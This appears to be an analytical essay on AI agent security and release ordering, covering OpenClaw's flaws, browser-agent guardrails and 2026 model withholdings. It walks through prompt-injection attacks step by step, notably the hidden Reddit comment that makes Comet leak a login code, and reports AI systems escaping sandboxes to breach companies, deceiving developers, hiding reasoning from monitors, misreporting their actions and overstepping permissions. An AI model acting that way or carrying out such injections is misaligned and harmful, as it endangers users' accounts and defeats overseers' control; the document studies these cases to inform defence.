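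OpenClaw 2.0 introduced official shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, and included some guardrails for them in the same release. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, lists role-based permissions, approval controls and audit records. These protections came late only for people who had been sharing agents since the winter.

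An audit by the security firm Trail of Bits shows why such permissions are hard to get right. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of them high severity and none critical. In some, a restriction did not carry over from one step of a task to the next. The auditors also concluded that when a company withdraws someone's access, the agent has to apply the change to long-running tasks already in progress. For example, if the temporary worker leaves at noon, a task the worker started at eleven should lose access to the accounts.

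OpenClaw's developers fixed every problem they could act on before the audit results were published in September. An audit like this needs finished code but no public users, so a developer could require one before release. Audits cost money, though, and OpenAI arranged this one through a programme for open-source projects. Steinberger, who describes himself at the start as a hobbyist with an experiment on a Mac in Vienna, would probably not have paid for one then.

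### Steinberger's defence

Steinberger thinks OpenClaw's security record is better than its reputation. According to his figures, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The team closed 746 of them as invalid and published 535 as real. It rejected reports marked critical at the highest rate, 95 out of 109.

He gives several examples of bad reports. One was a complaint that an attacker could run commands through the agent, which is designed to run commands. Another was a warning that a mode was dangerous, though it was already labelled that way. AI tools make such reports easy to write, but volunteers still have to read each one. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports because so many were worthless.

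In his talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger also criticised the standard 0-to-10 severity scores for flaws because they don't reflect how people use the software. One flaw with the maximum score allowed a device with reduced permissions to gain more. He argued that hardly anyone uses such devices with OpenClaw, since most people have either full access or none. Another alarming flaw could be exploited only if the owner exposed a secret key. This would go against the recommended set-up, in which only the owner's machine or private network can reach the agent.

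Suppose a million people run an agent. A flaw with a score of 10 that affects one installation in a thousand puts 1,000 of them at risk, while a flaw with a score of 5 that affects half of them puts 500,000 at risk. A developer with limited time should probably fix the second flaw first.

But the same argument counts against OpenClaw's defaults. A sandbox that is off by default has no severity score because it is a setting, not a flaw, yet it affects nearly every new user. Under OpenClaw's security policy, the team should close reports about expected behaviour as invalid, which would probably include a report that the agent runs commands without a sandbox. The total of 535 counts the places where OpenClaw failed to do what its developers intended, but it doesn't measure whether the protections they intended were sufficient.

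Help Net Security's list of problems includes exposed installations, so some owners had also ignored or misunderstood the recommended settings. Steinberger's argument would be stronger with a count of the installations reachable from the internet at the time of each serious flaw.

After the rejections, there were still 535 real flaws in 110 days, or nearly five a day. Fourteen were critical, about one every eight days. The team itself decided which reports were valid, so it had some reason to be strict. However, a project that publishes its flaws looks worse than one that fixes them quietly, and Steinberger says new reports had fallen considerably by the end of April. The later audit is consistent with that decline, though a single audit can't be compared directly with an open invitation to report flaws.

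### What OpenAI puts around these agents

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, while OpenClaw moved towards an independent foundation that OpenAI supports. He said he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use, and that this would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". He came close to admitting that the existing version was for people who could manage the safety risks themselves.

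OpenAI uses OpenClaw agents internally. In November 2026, *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* described the five controls that OpenAI combines around them: trusted services that manage the agents from outside, the sandbox from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring.

The sandbox and the automatic review limit what a hijacked agent can do, as they do in Codex. A separate identity lets the company see which agent took an action and withdraw only that agent's access. For monitoring, OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex describes an AI system that sorts alerts into expected behaviour, honest mistakes and cases that need attention, and passes its analysis to the security team.

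*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have full access to codebases and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, responds to bug reports in a chat channel, finds a fix and can merge it into the product's code. OpenAI seems to have decided that this much access is acceptable with several guardrails in place. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home can give it the same access without those guardrails.

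Some of these controls could have limited the harm at OpenClaw's launch. A sandbox was available, and giving an agent separate accounts requires no new technology. Automatic review was not ready, since OpenAI did not release its version until April 2026. None of these controls would have removed malicious skills from ClawHub, although the sandbox would have limited what a skill could do once an agent ran it.

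OpenClaw Enterprise, the version for companies, uses a similar combination. It began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. In September 2026, its developers announced it as suitable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 to follow later that year. Anyone can download the code, but the pilots make it a limited preview in practice. For companies, the project now follows the release order that the six cyber security agencies recommend.

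Lin gives a commercial reason for the change. Nearly a year after OpenClaw's launch, he writes, IT departments in most organisations still ban such agents by default, and companies say they need stronger security before they can adopt them. He is promoting the product meant to solve this problem, so he has a reason to stress it. If he is right, releasing first won OpenClaw hobbyists quickly but kept business users away for most of a year. The ban resembles Anderson's used-car market, because a company that can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one may refuse them all, including those whose developers took more care.

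### Hobbyists as a trial group

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, also defended OpenClaw's early release (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). He thought it was good that hobbyists tried such an agent before companies did, because AI systems can fail in ways that nobody imagines and the hobbyists' experience would reveal some of those failures while less was at stake. He also advised the average user to stay away from it.

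The hobbyists provided something like a preview, and companies benefited from it. But a preview has a limited number of informed participants. OpenClaw had no limit on users, and Shea-Blymyer himself doubted that most average users would fully understand the security problems. It could also harm people who had never installed it, such as anyone whose messages were in a user's inbox.

The lessons were also less surprising than he expected. Criminals had put malware in other software marketplaces before, and approval fatigue and the flaws in file handling were familiar problems. The public release was more useful for showing how fast criminals would arrive and which parts of the code were weakest. A preview would probably not have shown the former, but the developers could have prepared for malicious skills without knowing when they would appear.

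### Which cases get reported

A collection of cases like these can make releasing first look more dangerous than it is, because nobody writes about an agent released without a sandbox if nothing happens. OpenClaw drew attention because it was popular, and popular software attracts both criminals and researchers. Steinberger calls each published flaw in OpenClaw "a career trophy" for the person who finds it. VirusTotal, Snyk and Fort's company also sell security products, so a report about a famous agent is good advertising for them.

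The bias can appear even if the order of release makes no difference to the risk. Suppose developers release 100 agents before their guardrails and 100 with them. Early release attracts users, so 40 agents in the first group become famous, compared with 10 in the second. One agent in five has a serious incident, whatever its group, but journalists cover only the incidents that involve famous agents. Readers hear about eight incidents in the first group and two in the second, and conclude that releasing an agent before its guardrails is four times as dangerous.

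Obscure agents bias the record the other way. If a program with 500 users leaks their passwords, security companies may not be looking and nobody may write about it. The true number of incidents is therefore higher than reported for both groups, and nobody knows by how much. Even for OpenClaw, VirusTotal counted the malicious skills but not the people who installed them or the money they lost.

OpenClaw's fame probably sped up the repairs as well. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent all contributed engineers or code, OpenAI provided tools for finding flaws, and VirusTotal offered to work with the marketplace in the same post that exposed the malicious skills. An unknown project with the same problem would be unlikely to get a scanner within a week. Developers who cite OpenClaw as proof that guardrails can quickly follow a release are counting on help that most projects won't get.

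The bias matters less when the question is how a failure happened. The 314 skills from one publisher were malicious regardless of how many other marketplaces had none, and the scanner that came later did recognise them. To estimate risk, researchers would need to list the agents released in a given month, including obscure ones, record which guardrails were on by default, and follow each agent for a year.

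## Browser agents released in different orders

Browser agents allow a fairer comparison than a single famous case like OpenClaw. In 2025, Perplexity, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced or previewed agents that click, type and fill in forms on websites, often where the user is already logged in. All four faced the same threat, prompt injection from web pages, but released their agents and guardrails in different orders.

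The logins make the threat serious. A browser normally stops one website from reading what the user has open on another, so a page of hotel reviews can't read the user's email. This rule doesn't stop an agent from opening both, because the agent acts as the user, so a planted review only has to get the agent to open the email.

### Five launches

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released its browser agent first. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* reports that the company tested Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, with selected Windows users in June 2025 and then sold it to subscribers of its most expensive plan. The assistant could already send emails and buy things. PPC Land reports that Perplexity made Comet free for everyone on 2 October, after millions of people had joined a waitlist.

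OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent that browses on its own virtual computer, where users log in to a site only if the task needs it. Three months later, OpenAI released Atlas, which put the agent inside the user's own browser. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) calls this agent mode a preview, but every Plus, Pro and Business subscriber with a Mac could use it, so it was really a joint release.

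Anthropic offered its browser extension to 1,000 subscribers in a limited preview and promised to widen access as the guardrails improved (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*). Gülen (2025), in *Google details security guardrails for Chrome’s new AI agents*, reported that Google previewed Chrome's agent in September 2025 and published its security design in December, when wide release was still months away.

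| Agent | First audience | Guardrails at launch | Flaws and time to a fix | Added by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 9 July 2025 | $200-a-month subscribers and part of the waitlist | Too few to stop the agent posting a login code in Brave's test | Hidden text on a page: first fix in 2 days, apparent fix in 19, later found incomplete | Approval for logins and purchases; a detector for planted instructions |
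| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | All Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, outside some European countries | Confirmations, supervision on sensitive sites, network limits, no memory of past chats | OpenAI's own tests found the model open to data theft before launch | An optional mode that turns the agent off |
| Atlas agent mode, 21 October 2025 | All Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac | Supervision on sensitive sites, no downloads or code, optional logged-out mode | Clipboard attack within 2 days; puzzle attack reported 30 October, fixed by June 2026 | Training against simulated attacks; Atlas closed and its agent moved to other products |
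| Claude for Chrome, 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Confirmations, site permissions, blocked types of site | Puzzle attack reported 26 January 2026; the patch had failed as of June | Page scans and a check on each action; open to all paid plans |
| Chrome's agent, previewed September 2025 | Wide release only after the design was public | Second model, site limits, confirmations, page scans | Instructions in a web address fooled Chrome's older assistant; Google declined to fix it | Released as "auto browse", with the second model |

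Comet also had three months of limited release, similar to a preview, though Perplexity seems to have limited access by price and invitation rather than by the state of the guardrails. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes the approval step for logins and purchases as a new feature in November 2025, a month after Comet had opened to everyone, so Perplexity released the browser before that guardrail.

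ChatGPT agent launched with its main guardrails on, but OpenAI knew they were imperfect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, when using the visual browser, the model resisted 95% of irrelevant planted instructions, 78% of those meant to leak data already in the conversation, and 67% of those meant to make it fetch private data and leak it. A version of OpenAI's previous browser agent, Operator, had scored 80% and 75% on the two data-theft tests. So OpenAI gave a larger audience an agent whose model was somewhat more vulnerable to data theft, and relied on its other guardrails to make up the difference. The company acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than before.

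### How the guardrails work

The most common guardrail is a prompt for the user to approve purchases, messages and other actions with consequences. ChatGPT agent's model learned in training when to ask for approval, so it can fail to ask. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before 91% of the actions that required approval, a figure the company considers an underestimate. It asked before at least 99.9% of payments, important messages and changes to who can open a document.

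Chrome takes some of these decisions away from the model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that ordinary code compares each site with a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical portals, and makes the agent ask the user before opening them. The agent must also ask before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases and messages, writing only that the agent "will try to pause".

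A confirmation prompt is useless if the user isn't paying attention, so OpenAI's Watch Mode pauses the agent in an email or bank account whenever the user goes idle or leaves the conversation. A user can still be present without reading the prompts.

Logged-out browsing keeps the agent out of the accounts an attacker wants to reach. Websites recognise returning users by cookies, small files stored in the browser. In Atlas's logged-out mode, according to the OpenAI notes that Willison quotes, the agent doesn't use existing cookies and can't enter an account without specific approval. The travel agent could still compare flights to Lisbon, but a planted hotel review couldn't get it to read the inbox. The agent also couldn't find the invitation there, which is why the mode is optional. Willison complained at launch that Atlas's main defence seemed to be the user constantly watching the agent.

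Another approach is to limit which sites the agent may use. Anthropic's pilot blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, and users could grant or revoke access to any other site. Google's design sets the limits for each task. A gating function, which has no access to the web pages, decides which sites are relevant, and whether the agent may only read each one or may also click and type on it. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could only read the conference site, could read and act on the airline's site, and would have no access to the user's bank. Text planted on the conference page could then make the agent send stolen data to the airline, but not to any other site.

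An agent can leak a user's data just by opening a web address, for instance if the address leads to an attacker's page and contains the user's phone number. Chrome therefore lets the model open only known, public addresses.

Google did not have all of this ready. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act, and Parker admits that it is hard to get the balance right without seeing how the limits affect users' tasks. Publishing the design early let outsiders criticise it, but Google still had to see the agent in use before it could finish part of the guardrail.

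The last of the main guardrails is a second model that checks each action. In Chrome, the User Alignment Critic compares each action the main model proposes with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no page content, so text on a page can't mislead it directly. After a veto, the main model gets an explanation and plans again, and the user can take over after repeated vetoes. Claude in Chrome has a similar check, based on auto mode, but Anthropic notes that this check can access the latest screenshot. The screenshot lets it detect that a button leads somewhere unexpected, but also gives an attacker a way to put text in front of it.

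### The flaw in Comet

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrate in four steps what can happen without these guardrails. They work for Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent. They found that Comet passed web pages to its model without separating page text from the user's request.

1. The user opens a Reddit page and asks Comet to summarise it. One comment contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.
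2. The agent follows them to the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
3. It starts a login with that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
4. It opens the user's Gmail, reads the code, and posts the address and code as a reply on Reddit.

Anyone who reads the reply in time can take over the account. The user does nothing after the first click. A confirmation before posting would have given the user a chance to stop the reply, and an agent without the user's logins could not have opened Gmail. A second model should also have detected that summarising a Reddit page doesn't require reading email.

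Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix within two days. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, so Brave published its findings a week later. In further testing after publication, Brave found that similar attacks still worked. The time to a fix could be two days, 19 days or more than 26 days, depending on what counts as fixed.

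Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that Perplexity hired the security firm to test Comet before launch, and that the testers found four ways to extract private information from a user's Gmail. The cause was again that the agent trusted outside content. Brave found the same weakness only 16 days after Comet launched to subscribers. An audit gates a release only if the developer holds the product back until the repairs work.

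Researchers found more flaws as Comet's audience grew. Brave found that Comet would obey barely visible text in a screenshot. PPC Land reports that Brave notified Perplexity on 2 October, the day Comet became free, that it planned to publish the finding. Four days later, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described how hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity later raised its severity rating for that flaw.

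### The same attack on several agents

Most researchers attack one product at a time, which makes products hard to compare. LayerX, a browser security company, tried the same attack on six browser agents, including Comet, Atlas and Claude's extension. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent acts as if normal rules don't apply, the puzzle's next step is to open another page and copy the text there. That page redirects to the user's GitHub account, where the text is a set of login details.

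All six agents handed over the details. The test used a dummy file, and LayerX sells security products, but the result still counts against the idea that the order of release decides how safe an agent is. The agents from Anthropic's careful preview and OpenAI's joint release failed, as did Comet. Their confirmations mostly covered purchases and messages, whereas this attack involved copying something and typing it into a game. LayerX suggests that agents ask before reading data from any account.

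The companies' responses differed. When *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the attack in June 2026, LayerX listed Atlas as fixed and the Claude patch as failed. Perplexity had closed LayerX's report without acting on it. Three companies are too few to support a pattern, and LayerX had told Anthropic about the attack three months later than the others.

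Another common test ranked the products differently. An attack called HashJack places instructions after the # sign in a web address, in the part that the browser never sends to the website. According to Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*, Comet could be made to leak user data this way, while Atlas and Claude for Chrome resisted. Perplexity finished its fix on 18 November 2025. Google called the behaviour intended and did not change it, but the product tested was Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that predates the agent, so the test provides little evidence about Chrome's second model.

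### Why the comparison is weak

Comet has the worst public record of the five and had the fewest known guardrails at launch. This doesn't establish that one caused the other, because the products ran on different models, and one model can resist planted instructions better than another regardless of the guardrails around it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents, could not establish which model Comet used.

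Outside testers also gave the agents uneven attention. Comet was early, popular and made by a competitor of the people testing it, and Atlas attracted just as much interest. Fortune (2025) reported two days after Atlas launched that users were already sharing successful attacks, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons. Few outsiders could test Claude for Chrome while it had 1,000 users, so the lack of reported flaws in those months is weak evidence that it was safe.

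Openness about security also counts against a company, as it did for OpenClaw. Anthropic tested its extension on 123 cases and reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new guardrails and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The 11.2% figure applied to an experimental mode in which the agent acts without asking, and no comparable number exists for Comet at its launch. OpenAI published scores for ChatGPT agent's model but declined to say whether its December 2025 update to Atlas had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

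Earlier launches also informed later ones. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, Atlas was safer partly because OpenAI could learn from Comet, whose users had been exposed to some of the risks first. A later release may therefore be safer mostly because its developer knew more rather than because it took more care. Trajectory Labs' test of Claude and OpenAI models can't show which explanation is right either, since it left out the protections in both companies' browser products.

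Comparing versions of a single product avoids several of these problems. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its August guardrails and its new ones against the same attacker, which had 100 attempts in each setting. On the older model Claude Sonnet 4, the new guardrails cut the attack success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Keeping the old guardrails and switching to a better model, Opus 4.5, cut it only to 7.6%. So each attack was about five times as likely to succeed against a user who got the extension in August as against one who got the same model with November's guardrails. This is perhaps the best available estimate of how much waiting three months reduced the risk. It doesn't show that the preview produced the improvement, because Anthropic also used its own attackers and hired testers, and the company hasn't said how many attacks it learned about from the 1,000 users.

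### When the threat has no end

Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Later results support this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for instructions hidden in content that GPT-5.6 models processed as agents. Constantin's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (2026) explains that Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had used pop-ups to bypass Lockdown Mode and reach a user's whole chat history, and that OpenAI then patched the flaw.

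If OpenAI is right, waiting until prompt injection is solved would mean never releasing a browser agent. Some people would accept that. Willison wrote of Anthropic's pilot that he had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without complete protection. Chaikin and Sahib ask only for "robust defenses" before deployment, which leaves open how robust they must be.

A developer could instead choose a tolerable attack success rate. In August 2025, Anthropic said it wanted its rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it named no figure. Its later tests show why a figure alone would not have been enough.

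| Guardrails | Tested in | Attacks that succeeded without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | November 2025, on Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| November 2025 | November 2025, on Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| November 2025 | 2026, on Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The August guardrails halved successful attacks in the first test but stopped less than a quarter of them in the next. The November guardrails looked much better at first, but they hardly helped when Anthropic tried stronger attacks from professional testers. The tests count attacks in different ways, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but both sets of guardrails did worse in the later test. With a pass mark of 2%, the extension would have passed in November 2025 and failed badly in 2026 without having changed.

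Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports much better results for the version the company opened to all paid plans in 2026. With page scans and a check on each action, no attack in the newer test succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The history of earlier scores is a reason to expect worse results in a future test.

The number of victims also depends on how many people use the agent. Suppose every user meets one planted page a year. With 1,000 users and an 11.2% success rate, 112 attacks succeed. With a million users and a 0.3% rate, 3,000 succeed. Each user's risk is about 37 times lower in the second case, but there are about 27 times as many victims. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff, since a thousand times as many people also get the benefit, but a developer who reports only the percentage leaves out the rise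 in victims.

Limits that code enforces don't depend on solving prompt injection, so a developer can finish and check them before launch. The gate could therefore apply to each permission instead of the whole product. The travel agent could compare flights for everyone, logged out, at launch. It could pay on a short list of airline sites once the spending cap worked, since a bank can usually refund a fraudulent ticket. Permission to read the inbox while visiting unfamiliar websites would come last, after the agent passed a test with a stated number of attack attempts. The developer would repeat the test whenever testers brought stronger attacks. If the agent failed a later round, the developer would have to withdraw that permission, and users who relied on it would complain.

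## Launches held back for safeguards in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model from general release because of safety concerns, and OpenAI also stopped part of its training. Most of what outsiders know about these delays comes from the two companies, which benefit from looking careful.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) attributes the decision to exploitation risks. One condition for a wider release was that defenders first harden critical systems.

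A model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous while it is held back, provided that other people use the time to repair the flaws it could find. They can work faster if they have the model, which is a reason to give some of them early access. Anthropic's browser extension, by contrast, would have been no safer if the company had held it back for three months without working on it.

The personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government halted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, and that in July "the model came back with the government in the loop". The post adds that on 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and reserved Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations. Access rules and government involvement therefore seem to have allowed these releases. Anthropic's April condition had no measurable threshold, so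 outsiders can't check whether anyone met it. The government was also divided. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos two days after the September launch.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's delays began with an accident in July 2026, when agents it was testing internally for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* (2026), an agent escaped its containment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face's systems. No outside attacker was directing the agents.

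OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a gap in the company's monitoring. OpenAI had focused on agents in internal use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Its containment also appears to have been too weak, since OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write and network controls that prevent one compromised component from opening a route to the internet on its own.

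OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its customers' products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, the public had a guardrail that the company's own test agents lacked. The agents lacked it because a test of how well a model can hack is worthless unless the safeguards that make it refuse are switched off. Only the limits on the test environment can then contain the model, so a developer needs its strictest sandbox for these tests.

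Infosecurity Magazine covered OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). By mid-August, the magazine had also reported that Claude escaped a test and breached three companies, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

### What the August pause bought

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, requires safeguards for such a model during development, "irrespective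 of deployment plans". OpenAI therefore stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that testing and security around the model would also expand before any release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Agents under test attack Hugging Face; a two-week training pause follows |
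| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical ability in Astra and pauses non-compliant work |
| 28 August | The large training run it had held back restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | Phased release of GPT-6 Astra begins |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Dots launch on GPT-6 Astra |

The most expensive addition was a new monitoring system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring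 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

An agent could do a lot in an hour, so this system can't replace a sandbox. It is better suited to catching slow misbehaviour and showing engineers the gaps in the sandbox. OpenAI's customer version stops suspicious activity automatically, which should be faster but will interrupt more legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

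| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disguised requests for harmful hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack decoy systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | 0% |
| Resisted instructions planted in outside content | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

These improvements are large, but they come from comparing two different models, not one model before and after the pause. OpenAI attributes them to changes starting with the data used in the earliest stage of training, and much of that work must have been done before August. The delay more certainly gave OpenAI time for the isolation, the encryption of the model's files, the monitoring and a set of tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its report to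 caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

The monitors, one of the new guardrails, rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and this reasoning is less reliable evidence than before. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

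OpenAI released Astra in stages. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, got access first, with ordinary subscribers to follow. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the institute's findings that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, still found the behaviour concerning because Astra was unsure whether the setting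 was simulated and also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI's tests had suggested the opposite. Many of them measured whether Astra obeys stated restrictions, so one possible explanation is that it respects explicit limits but oversteps where none are set. Gray Swan, one of OpenAI's outside testers, measured how well Astra resists planted instructions, but not whether it attacks on its own initiative.

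### The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of an agent's actions can't tell that it exceeded its instructions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*,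 and Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also report that the model fell short on safety. Kobie mentions that it failed to stay within the scope of tasks.

This is the clearest gated release of the year, because the model failed tests before its launch and was not released. Jain described the failure as a decline from the previous model. A standard of "no worse than the last release" is easy to apply and stops safety from slipping a little with each version, but it allows any fault the last release already had. If the institute is right about GPT-6 Astra, a successor could attack just as many simulated targets and still pass.

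OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models from the same base while it works on the failings. The halt did not lead to a fix for this version, so the value of the delay depends on how much better the later models turn out.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision and deserves credit, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that a company made it alone. A developer loses money by waiting, and its rivals may not wait. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. He expected some people to dismiss the halt as a publicity stunt, and pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That makes the stunt theory less plausible, though a company can be sincere about a danger and also welcome the publicity.

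### Dots, a day later

On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run around the clock. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software among their uses. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and look for useful work without being asked. One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

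TechSpot doubted the timing because OpenAI had just held back a model for acting without permission, and dots are useful largely because they act without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Meta's rival agent, Muse, had become hugely popular the week before (AsiaOne, *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, 2026).

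OpenAI argues that dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which had passed its tests, and that they launched with their own guardrails. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) names three of these guardrails.

Each dot has a protected workspace with its own cloud computer and browser, so a planted instruction that takes over one dot doesn't automatically reach the user's laptop or another dot. But the user can connect apps to the workspace and even give the dot access to the laptop, and each connection adds to what a hijacked dot could access.

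Users can also write Custom Rules about what their dots may do. For the travel agent, a rule might require it to ask before cancelling anything. Some limits apply without a rule. A dot's unrequested background research uses read-only tools, so it can't send messages or control a browser. Purchases need approval, and users have to change passwords themselves.

The third guardrail is a separate check before a dot acts, using Auto-review from Codex with added instructions for dots. To test it, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action became forbidden, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user allowed it. It made 30 of these cases in each of six categories, such as unapproved spending. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, which was also a weakness of Anthropic's first classifier.

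OpenAI released the agent and its guardrails together, at first to Pro and Business Premium subscribers. It didn't need public use to gather realistic data because employees had already supplied it. The system card gives unusually detailed results for an agent's launch day.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 runs with 166 malicious emails among 500 | No successful attack |
| 2,638 attempts by an attacker that revised its emails | No successful attack |
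| Permission or scope changes in the middle of a task | Handled correctly in 45 of 49 cases |
| Moderate overstepping after 5 related tasks in between | 8.6% of runs |
| The same after 10 tasks in between | 19.7% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra persisting after a warning forbade an action | 15.0% to 17.4% of runs |

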